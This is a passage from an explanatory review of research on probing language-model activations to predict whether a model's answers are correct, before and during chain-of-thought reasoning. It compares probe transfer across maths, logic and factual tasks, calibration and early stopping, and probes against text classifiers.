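A weak signal is roughly what one should expect at this point. The models always took their most probable next token, so the full internal state at the end of the question already determines the answer. But a probe reads only one token at one layer, often about halfway up. The layers above may still have most of the calculation to do, and some of it may happen only while the model writes its first tokens. At that stage, the probe is using something closer to an estimate of difficulty, such as how many quantities the problem involves or how familiar its type is. If the model is going to make an error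 on the third step, the activations the probe reads may not yet contain any trace of it.

### What a probe can predict before the reasoning starts

When a model reasons in writing and picks its tokens partly at random, that randomness also limits how well a probe can predict success before the reasoning starts. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and a 50% chance of solving each problem in the other half, and a probe's scores match these chances exactly. If we pick one successful attempt and one failed attempt at random, the probe ranks them correctly 54% of the time and gives them equal scores 40% of the time. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is 0.74. No probe applied before the reasoning could do better on these problems, however much data it had.

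Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how much such a probe can predict. They trained logistic regression probes on activations from the few formatting tokens between the question and the model's reply, and used validation data to choose the layer and token. They compared results across datasets for five models, including GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Probes trained and tested on GSM8K had an AUROC between 0.629 and 0.767.

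These scores reflect more than the wording or length of the question. In the two Qwen2.5-Math models, the GSM8K probes scored between 0.717 and 0.784, depending on the model and on whether its answer came from one attempt or a vote over five. A classifier based on the words in the question reached at most 0.58, and one based on its length reached at most 0.66. So the model's activations contain some information about whether it will solve a word problem before it starts writing, even when the solution will be long.

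Probes also transferred between maths datasets. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a second set of probes on MATH, a collection of harder competition-style problems, and in six of the seven set-ups these scored between 0.692 and 0.730 on GSM8K. The probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.515. With GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, the MATH-trained probe scored 0.725, compared with 0.629 for the one trained on GSM8K. The model solved about 93% of GSM8K problems at that setting, so the GSM8K-trained probe had relatively few failures to learn from.

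This makes transfer to GSM8K look more feasible than it did from the scores of trivia-trained probes, because a probe trained on another maths dataset can detect much of the signal. But the two studies used different models, prompts and kinds of probe, and Lugoloobi and colleagues trained no probes on trivia. A clean test would be to train a trivia probe and a MATH probe on the same model, then try both on GSM8K while letting the model write out its reasoning.

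More reasoning might make success harder to predict, since more of the work happens after the probe reads the activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's average AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort goes from low to high. Most of that fall comes from AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so the AUROC depends on where the probe ranks two failures. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC hardly changes (0.848 to 0.855). It falls from 0.767 to 0.680 on GSM8K, and from 0.793 to 0.691 on nearly 3,000 problems from the AMC, a competition for school students. The effect is therefore probably real on some datasets, but much smaller than the average suggests.

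### Adding one step at a time

GSM8K differs from trivia in so many ways that results on it can't establish which difference makes a probe fail. Poulis and colleagues isolate one possible cause, the number of steps, with nine controlled tasks. They label statements as true or false, so their results don't directly measure how well a probe predicts the model's own answers. In both settings, though, a probe's success depends partly on how much the model has worked out when its activations are read.

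| Task | What it takes to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
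| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Munich, Athens, Berlin, Paris, Boston, Beijing. |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

All six factual tasks rely on the same knowledge about where cities are, so a model that fails on the harder ones doesn't lack the facts. Half the examples in each task are true. The results in false equations are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate often isn't enough to tell that they're wrong. Each factual task has between 1,594 and 2,000 statements, and each arithmetic task has 1,000 equations. 70% of the examples are for training.

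Poulis and colleagues ran the tasks through instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. At each layer, they fitted a logistic regression to the final token's activation. The numbers below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Facts early, arithmetic late

Probes can detect truth at very different depths depending on the task. For simple city statements, the probe is almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. Probes also reach near-perfect scores on negated statements, pairs of facts and two-city counts in the early to middle layers, but on equations and longer counts they do so only in much later layers. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-operation equations has an AUROC of only about 0.65.

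Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the different work each task requires. The model can recall where Paris is, but it has to calculate 37 + 15, and earlier research places arithmetic in the middle and late layers. So no single layer is best for every task. Researchers often choose a layer by finding where the gap between the class averages is largest relative to the spread within each class, and that ratio also peaks at different layers for different tasks.

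In Llama 3.1 8B, the trivia-trained probe scores no higher than 0.548 on GSM8K at any layer, so reading too early a layer can't fully explain its failure. The layer used for trivia is 14 of 32, around the depth where equations are only starting to become readable. Late calculation may explain why the signal is weak at that layer, but not why the trivia direction also fails at later ones.

Reading activations from too early a layer causes another problem. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on simple city statements have an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions, but by the middle layers they transfer well. Probes from layers 4 and 16 look equally good on held-out city statements, but the layer 4 probe is largely detecting something that flips when a "not" appears.

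Bürger and colleagues' two truth directions, one general and one sensitive to polarity, account for this change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explains more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share is shrinking. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a passing stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

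### A missed signal and a weak one

Probes trained on simple city statements transfer well to negations, pairs of facts and two-city counts, at least in later layers. At layer 25, the layer used for most of the transfer tests, they do much worse on counts over five or six cities. Training on a harder task doesn't fix this. Even the probe trained on two-city counts scores only 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for one trained on five-city counts.

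The two-city task needs no counting. The example in the table is true if both cities are in France, so the model can check it like two facts joined by "and". This shortcut doesn't work for longer lists. Poulis and colleagues tested lists of three, four and five cities, and the target-trained score fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, then hardly changed. A probe trained on two-city counts may have learned only whether both facts hold, which is of little use for judging a count.

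Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, and the same experiment helps separate difficulty from length. If length were the cause, the score should keep falling as the list grows from three cities to five. The sudden drop at three fits the need to count much better. There is no similar check for the equations, where every extra operation also adds numbers and brackets.

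Transfer also weakens quickly as arithmetic equations gain operations. Probes trained on one-operation equations do well on new equations of the same kind, worse on two operations and worse still on three. Probes trained on two operations score below 0.65 on three. However, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scores only 0.59 when the prompt asks whether the equation is correct. That score comes from only 300 test equations and is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction, so there could be almost no signal for a probe to detect.

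The model may still represent whether these equations are true. The 700 training equations were enough for one operation, but a weaker signal takes more examples to find, and the model may hold intermediate results at earlier tokens.

The probe's low score on three-operation equations has two possible explanations. Llama-3.1-8B may be unable to tell true equations from false ones when it has to answer immediately, in which case a probe shouldn't be able to either. Or the information may be in the model's activations and the probe is failing to read it, which must be the case if the model answers most of the equations correctly. Asking the model to judge the 300 test equations would help considerably in deciding between these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues leave measuring the model's own performance to future work.

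### From equations back to facts

Transfer from arithmetic to factual recall works surprisingly well. A probe trained on one-operation equations has an average AUROC of 0.96 on the first three factual tasks at layer 25, although its training data contains no cities, countries or even words. This is evidence against the idea that arithmetic and factual truth have nothing in common inside the model. The two-operation probe transfers only weakly under the same conditions.

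It is tempting to infer that equations and city facts share nearly the same direction. But a high transfer score can also come from a small overlap, if the target task is easy enough. Suppose that the variation within each class is bell-shaped and equally large in every direction. If the averages for true and false statements lie $D$ standard deviations apart, and the probe direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the line between them, then

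$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A probe at an angle of about 73 degrees has $\cos\theta = 0.3$. On an easy task with $D = 8$, it still scores 0.96, while a perfectly aligned probe makes almost no errors. On a hard task with $D = 1.3$, it scores 0.61, while a perfectly aligned probe scores 0.82, like the target-trained probe on five-city counts. The same partial overlap therefore looks like excellent transfer on the easy task and near-failure on the hard one.

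These figures are only an illustration, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. But the classes are indeed much further apart in the easy tasks. The truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance in the activations for simple city statements and 29% for pairs of facts, but about 1% for one-operation equations and five-city counts, and 0.5% for three-operation equations. Transfer from equations to facts is therefore a much easier test than transfer to multi-step problems, and a probe that passes it may still be useless on GSM8K.

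### Asking the model to judge

In the tests above, apart from the 0.59 on three-operation equations, the model only read each statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. This changed the probe directions a great deal, and for simple facts, negations and pairs of facts, the new directions are almost at right angles to the old ones. But different ways of asking for a judgement, such as "TRUE or FALSE", produce directions closely aligned with each other.

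Probes trained on bare statements often lose accuracy when the question is added. The losses are sharp but limited to certain layers for simple facts and their negations, and consistently large for counting tasks. Arithmetic probes lose less accuracy. Their largest loss is on one-operation equations at layer 12, where there was little signal even without the question.

Training the probe with the question in place improves transfer from equations to facts. Probes trained on one-operation equations go from 0.96 to 1.0 on the first three factual tasks, and those trained on two operations reach 0.96. The question doesn't help with the harder tasks, and it can make truth harder to detect. In some cases, a probe trained on the target task itself peaks at a lower score than it does on bare statements, and for two-city counts the signal appears at a much later layer.

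Several controls help identify the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop makes almost no difference, so the change isn't due to the different final character. Removing "Answer:" while keeping the question gives directions close to those for bare statements. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with "Read the following sentence" or the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright" shifts the directions less than the full prompt does, and transfer is then similar to transfer without a prompt. The improvement seems to require both a request for a judgement and a cue to give it.

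One explanation is that the probe now detects the answer the model is about to give, which at "Answer:" is something like "yes" or "no", whether the statement is about Paris or 37 + 15. Such a probe would transfer perfectly between tasks the model can judge and fail on tasks it can't, which fits the scores of 1.0 on city facts and 0.59 on three-operation equations. It would also be less useful, because anyone could get the same information by letting the model answer. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

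In all four models, the main limit is that probes transfer well among the first three factual tasks but poorly to the counting tasks, with or without instructions. The benefit of asking for a judgement varies more between models. In the Llama models it mainly improves transfer from equations to simple facts, and in the Gemma models from counting to simple facts. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. A larger model might well count five cities or check three operations in a single pass, and its probes would then start to fail at a later step.

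## Reading the model while it reasons

When a model writes a chain of thought, it spreads the calculation over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Each token becomes part of its input, so later activations can use intermediate results. In the garden problem from GSM8K, for example, if the model writes that there are 8 purple flowers instead of 18, a probe applied after that point has an actual mistake to detect. The randomness that limits prediction from the question also matters less as the chain grows, because the model has already made more of its random choices.

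A probe can read the model's activations after each reasoning step or intermediate answer, at a set point such as the 500th token, or at every token, with the scores combined into one prediction. Some studies instead read them after a given percentage of the reasoning chain. This shows where in the chain the signal appears, but a live monitor couldn't use this method because the chain's length isn't known until it ends.

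Someone who reads "there seems to be a mistake in the options" in the reasoning text also learns something about the likely answer, without access to the activations. A probe applied during reasoning should therefore be compared with a classifier that reads the same text.

### Judging each intermediate answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again, so a single chain can contain several answers to judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used this to train probes on six open models: QwQ-32B and five models that learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Their procedure has four steps:

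1. Split the chain into paragraphs, and start a new chunk at any paragraph with a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. Have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extract the answer that each chunk reaches and compare it with the reference. Merge chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one.
3. Record the last layer's activation at the chunk's final token.
4. Train a small network to predict whether the chunk's answer is right. The search over settings allowed a plain linear probe, and ended up with one in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

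The datasets are GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. Each training set has at most 1,000 problems but thousands of chunks.

Probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B have an in-distribution AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The last figure contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that all the probes score above 0.7. They give the other models' scores only in a chart. Larger models generally did better, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B passed 0.9 on AIME, though on a test set of only 104 answers to 25 problems. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026), Dong, Yan and colleagues report lower scores, between 0.67 and 0.76, for last-token probes in two small Qwen3 models on AIME and AMC problems.

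Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the probe's probabilities match how often the answers are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that are right. If 70% of the answers scored around 0.8 are right, that group's gap is 0.1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. The table gives ECE, with the Brier score in brackets. The column headings for the first five models omit the prefix "R1-Distill".

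| Dataset | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.05 (0.17) | 0.03 (0.07) | 0.04 (0.16) | 0.02 (0.11) | 0.01 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.13) |
| MATH | 0.03 (0.14) | 0.07 (0.10) | 0.04 (0.12) | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.06 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.10) |
| AIME | 0.10 (0.11) | 0.10 (0.18) | 0.14 (0.12) | 0.09 (0.15) | 0.13 (0.10) | 0.08 (0.13) |
| KnowLogic | 0.07 (0.23) | 0.03 (0.19) | 0.09 (0.20) | 0.06 (0.21) | 0.10 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.15) |

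Most of the errors are small, but not all are below 0.1, contrary to what the paper states. A low ECE also doesn't show that a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe that gave every answer the same probability $p$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are right, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. On KnowLogic, about 45% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's test answers are right, going by the probe's accuracy, precision and recall, so this constant guess would have a Brier score of 0.25. The actual probe's score is 0.23. QwQ-32B's probe on GSM8K has an ECE of only 0.03, but it accepts nearly every answer, right or wrong.

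R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced 11,228 test answers to 1,317 GSM8K problems, between eight and nine per problem, and many presumably repeat an earlier answer. A probe could therefore get a high AUROC just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would be a stricter test, but the paper doesn't report one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the probe at the ends of earlier paragraphs, before the model had stated the answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way into a chunk, 69% halfway, 74% near the end and 79% at its peak. About 70% of the answers are correct, so always guessing "correct" would do about as well as the probe's early predictions. The AUROC also rises, which is better evidence that the signal grows as the answer approaches.

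A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, did much worse on MATH than the reasoning model's probe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains strengthens a model's ability to check itself. However, the instruct model's probe had one training example per problem, while the reasoning model's had about six, so the difference in data could explain part of the gap.

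### Between mathematics and logic

The next table gives the AUROC of every transferred probe. "Logic" is KnowLogic, and the name before the arrow is the training dataset.

| Transfer | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → MATH | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| MATH → GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K → AIME | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
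| MATH → AIME | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K → Logic | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| MATH → Logic | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Logic → GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Logic → MATH | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Logic → AIME | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH in every model except QwQ-32B. Zhang and colleagues write that the probe does not "stably generalize" between mathematics and logic, but this seems too pessimistic for ranking answers. Averaged over the six models, the probe trained on logic scores 0.81 on MATH, only slightly below the 0.84 of the probe trained on GSM8K.

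Transfer in the other direction looks worse, but the target task is also harder to probe. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the MATH-trained probe scores 0.63 on KnowLogic and a probe trained on KnowLogic itself scores only 0.67, so most of the weakness comes from the task. The GSM8K-trained probe scores 0.56, so it misses some signal that a probe can read. The same comparison isn't possible for the other five models because their tables repeat almost identical in-distribution scores, apparently by mistake.

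The probes' probabilities transfer less well than their rankings, as did the cut-offs of trivia-trained probes. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the logic-trained probe's ECE is 0.17 on GSM8K and 0.19 on MATH, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for target-trained probes. On AIME, the transferred probes have an ECE between 0.25 and 0.31. Only about 12% of the AIME test answers were right, by the same back-calculation as before, compared with 77% in the MATH training data. A probe trained on mostly right answers will overestimate the chance that an AIME answer is right, even if it ranks the answers well.

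The ranking may be good because all these probes read at the same kind of moment, when the model has just committed to an answer. The activation there may reflect how settled the model is, whatever the topic. But the text might reflect this too, since a model that reaches the same number four times is probably more reliable than one that reaches four different numbers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a classifier that reads only the text, so their results can't show that the activations add anything to it.

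### Stopping the model early

A probe that recognises a correct answer could let a model stop reasoning instead of rechecking that answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. They used the probe to score each intermediate answer in turn and accepted the first whose probability of being correct passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and kept accuracy at 88.6%, the same as without early stopping. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a loss of roughly two problems. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when the model stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

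This probe was also trained on MATH. A threshold relies on accurate probabilities, so the same rule would be risky on AIME, where an overconfident probe would often stop at a wrong answer.

### Turning a series of scores into a prediction

Zhang and colleagues score one answer at a time. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the probe's score over the entire prompt and chain of thought. It tests seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

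Their mathematics probe learns from ProcessBench, a collection of worked solutions labelled for errors. They put each solution into a template that ends with the question of whether the reasoning contains an error. The probe is a nonlinear network that reads many layers. When it runs over the model's own reasoning, it keeps the largest value so far of each entry in its internal vector:

$$\bar z_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

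It then converts $\bar z_t$ into a probability of error, which gives one score per token. Without this pooling, the score changes by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the score at an arbitrary token is nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues can rely on single tokens because they choose tokens where an answer has just appeared.

Next, Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarise the series with six groups of features:

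- averages, maxima and spread;
- overall trend, including slopes and drops;
- differences between the first, middle and last thirds of the chain;
- sudden changes where the prompt ends and the chain begins;
- peaks, long runs at one level and how often the score crosses its own average;
- where the highest scores occur, and ratios between parts of the series.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, turns these features into a prediction. Suppose one chain has the scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and another has 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6. Both end at 0.6, but the first crosses its average once and the second twice. Features that measure this kind of instability were the most useful for predicting mathematical errors.

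To test generalisation within MATH, they trained the random forest on six of its seven categories and tested it on the seventh. It beat the probe's single pooled score in 38 of the 49 combinations of model and category, with a mean gain of 6.3 AUROC points. The comparison favours the random forest, though, because it was trained on labelled answers from the other six categories, while the underlying probe was trained only on ProcessBench. Retraining the probe on the same six categories would show how much of the gain comes from the shape of the series.

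Transfer between datasets is weaker. For the five Llama and Qwen models, a random forest trained on either GSM8K or MATH gave no gain on the other. The two Gemma models gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on GSM8K, where their single scores were the lowest of all, down to an AUROC of 0.31. Reversing that score's ranking would give 0.69, so a good part of the largest gain may come from the forest learning to do this.

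Chrabąszcz and colleagues stress that the gain is largest where the single score is weakest, with a correlation of −0.93 on GSM8K. Some of this correlation follows from how the gain is calculated, as the new score minus the old one. If the new score were the same for every model, the correlation would be exactly −1.

On mathematics, the random forest reaches nearly its best performance with the first 5% of the chain. Few models can have made the decisive mistake by then, so the features probably measure something closer to difficulty, as probes on GSM8K do before the model starts to write. The first 5% is also longer in longer chains (100 tokens of 2,000, but 500 of 10,000), so features that depend on the excerpt's size could reveal the chain's final length, which probably predicts errors. With fixed token counts, which a live monitor could use, performance on mathematics is still rising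 at 4,000 tokens.

As a text-only comparison, Qwen3-8B read each chain and predicted whether the final answer would be right. Its balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally, was between 0.52 and 0.58 for the four models reported, barely above guessing. But Qwen3-8B wasn't trained for this task, so we can't infer from this result how well a trained text classifier would do.

### Probes against a trained text classifier

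In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) compared probes with a text classifier on three mathematics datasets (AQuA, an Olympiad collection and Chinese school exercises called cn-k12) and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each combination of dataset and model, they trained a small nonlinear probe at every tenth of the reasoning chain, using 10,000 problems, half of them solved correctly. The text classifier used BERT to read the question and the reasoning so far. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the probe first and the text classifier second.

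| Model and dataset | Before reasoning | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 / 53.5 | 60.1 / 53.5 | 69.4 / 50.6 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 / 69.1 | 76.5 / 67.4 | 75.9 / 66.9 |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 69.1 / 66.2 | 67.2 / 64.3 | 70.9 / 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 / 60.1 | 65.1 / 63.7 | 80.2 / 71.8 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 / 68.8 | 74.2 / 68.6 | 75.9 / 69.6 |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 67.1 / 65.5 | 67.8 / 64.8 | 71.4 / 68.5 |

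The probe usually beats the text classifier, by between 1 and 19 points in this table, but the text classifier does surprisingly well. On Mistral's AQuA answers, it is slightly ahead of the probe from 60% to 90% of the way through. Afzal and colleagues found a likely reason in the chains. When Mistral goes wrong, it often writes that none of the options fits.

BERT is also a fairly weak baseline. Its input is limited to 512 tokens, so some of the longer chains probably didn't fit, and it is much smaller than the models whose reasoning it evaluates. A stronger text model might close more of the gap.

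Probing later in the reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. For Llama on the Olympiad problems, the probe is as accurate before the reasoning starts as at the end. Afzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the important information early. But the probe could also do well by predicting which problems need long solutions. The study cut every chain off at 512 tokens, and the Olympiad chains average 402, so many must have hit the limit. A chain that stops before its answer presumably counts as wrong. Each probe in the comparison was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the results don't show whether probes transfer to other datasets.

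### Checking single steps outside mathematics

Process reward models, which are language models trained to score reasoning steps from their text, provide a more demanding text-only comparison. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a small transformer probe that reads activations from every layer across a whole step. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, and the largest reward models have about 800 times as many. For the main experiment, on Qwen3-8B, either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself labelled the steps in about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The probe then had to find wrong steps in planning tasks, general-knowledge questions and new mathematics problems.

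The measure here is PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. The steps are ranked from most to least suspicious. At each cut-off, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong steps that are flagged. A random ranking scores roughly the share of steps that are wrong, which for Qwen3-8B is 0.13 in mathematics, 0.53 in planning and 0.12 in general knowledge. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance in mathematics but no better than chance in planning.

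The table averages the scores within each domain. The reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest reward model overall on Qwen3-8B. The probe for Qwen3-8B was trained on labels that Qwen3-8B itself produced.

| Model being checked | Method | Mathematics | Planning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.498 | 0.801 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 0.514 | 0.738 | 0.382 |
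| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 0.403 | 0.481 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reward model | 0.343 | 0.555 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-32B | Probe | 0.631 | 0.728 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reward model | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.314 |

On Qwen3-8B, the probe matches the reward model in mathematics and outperforms it elsewhere. This is good evidence that a probe trained on mathematical reasoning can generalise to other kinds. Ni and colleagues report the same pattern for the other two models, which wrote in their native reasoning mode, but the scores are more mixed. On Qwen3-32B, the probe does much worse than the reward model in mathematics, mostly because of GSM8K, where it scores 0.535 and the reward model scores 0.930. On general knowledge for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller reward model, Skywork-PRM-1.5B, averages 0.396 and outperforms both the probe and the larger reward model.

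So a model that reads only the text often does as well as the probe, but it needs much more compute. The activations still seem to add information. When Ni and colleagues combined a reward model's score with the score from another version of their probe, which reads attention weights and output scores, PR-AUC rose on all three mathematics datasets. With one reward model, it rose from 0.586 to 0.613 on MATH and from 0.613 to 0.674 on GSM8K.

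Varied training problems also help a probe generalise. Ni and colleagues trained probes on two sets of 2,000 mathematics problems, one with very similar problems and one with very different ones. Outside mathematics, the probes trained on similar problems had an average PR-AUC of 0.525, compared with 0.578 for those trained on different ones.

### From recall to reasoning

None of these studies trains a correctness probe on factual recall and tests it while a model reasons. Ni and colleagues test transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics to general knowledge. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trains probes on chains of thought for MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, and tests them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need several steps. These probes predict which of the four options the model will choose, not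 whether that option is correct.

Boppana and colleagues tested probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Linear probes performed near chance, so the researchers switched to attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far. These transferred to GPQA well enough that further training on 20 GPQA questions barely improved them. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

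Gemini 2.5 Flash served as a comparison for the probes. It read the chain so far and named the option DeepSeek-R1 had settled on. On MMLU, the probe could predict the choice long before Gemini could, but on GPQA-Diamond the two improved at more similar rates. Gemini's instructions were to reply "N/A" rather than guess when the chain didn't yet point to an answer. A text model that answered the MMLU questions itself might also predict the choice early, because it and DeepSeek-R1 would usually both pick the right option.

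These results show that a probe trained on recall-heavy chains can find the model's intended answer during harder reasoning, but not that it can identify whether that answer is right. This would be easy to test with Zhang and colleagues' procedure, by training a probe on a reasoning model's answers to trivia questions and applying it to the intermediate answers in the model's MATH solutions. The probe could then be compared with one trained on MATH and with a text classifier.

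## Whether tasks share one direction or have separate ones

If a probe trained on trivia fails on word problems but a new probe trained on word problems succeeds, the model may represent correctness along a different direction for each kind of task. Every new kind of task would then need its own labelled examples. Alternatively, the tasks may share a direction that training on trivia alone doesn't find, because features that track correctness only in trivia questions predict it just as well there. In that case, a probe trained on varied enough tasks could work on a kind of task that wasn't in its training data.

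### Transfer between question sets

Azizian and colleagues argue that tasks have separate directions. They tested three instruction-tuned models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B) on seven datasets: general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions about a passage of text (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ), simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) and harder ones (GSM8K). A language model judged whether the answers were right. The logistic regression probes read the activation at the end of the answer, at either the last layer or three quarters of the way up the model.

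Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge sets, but not between these and biology or mathematics. Probes trained on the target datasets did substantially better, so there was a signal that the transferred probes missed. Biology questions presumably also test mostly factual recall, so the difference between recall and reasoning can't fully explain where transfer failed.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that correctness is easiest to detect at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes at the last token of the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on a mathematics dataset, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 at the last token of the whole reply. The probes could also help pick the right answer from 30 attempts at the same question, so they detect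 more than how hard a question is.

Better placement didn't make the probes generalise well across tasks. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between ten datasets in four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The datasets include trivia, mathematics, film reviews, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. The transferred probes rarely beat a simple baseline, the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. Logits are the raw scores the model converts into next-token probabilities, so a low one suggests the model was unsure of part of its answer. The probes that did beat the baseline mostly transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual question or two kinds of common-sense problem. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals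 of truth and no universal one.

The reported transfer score is either the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so a reversed signal also counts as transfer. This score can't fall below 0.5, so the fact that most of the scores are above 0.5 is little evidence of transfer. The comparison with logits is more useful, but it tests whether a transferred probe adds anything to the model's output probabilities, rather than whether the tasks share a direction. If the tasks share a direction that tracks the model's confidence, the logits will partly reflect that confidence too, and the logit baseline will do well because of the shared signal.

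Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain why transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics was asymmetric. A difference in task difficulty might explain it, since the same partial overlap between the two tasks' directions gives a better score on the easier task.

### The angle between two probes

The usual measure of how closely two probe directions agree is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A \rVert\, \lVert w_B \rVert},$$

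which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the probes of Azizian and colleagues, it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most other pairs. They describe these pairs as nearly orthogonal, meaning close to right angles.

That description is too strong. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Activation vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B have 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in that space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.3 would indicate substantial overlap.

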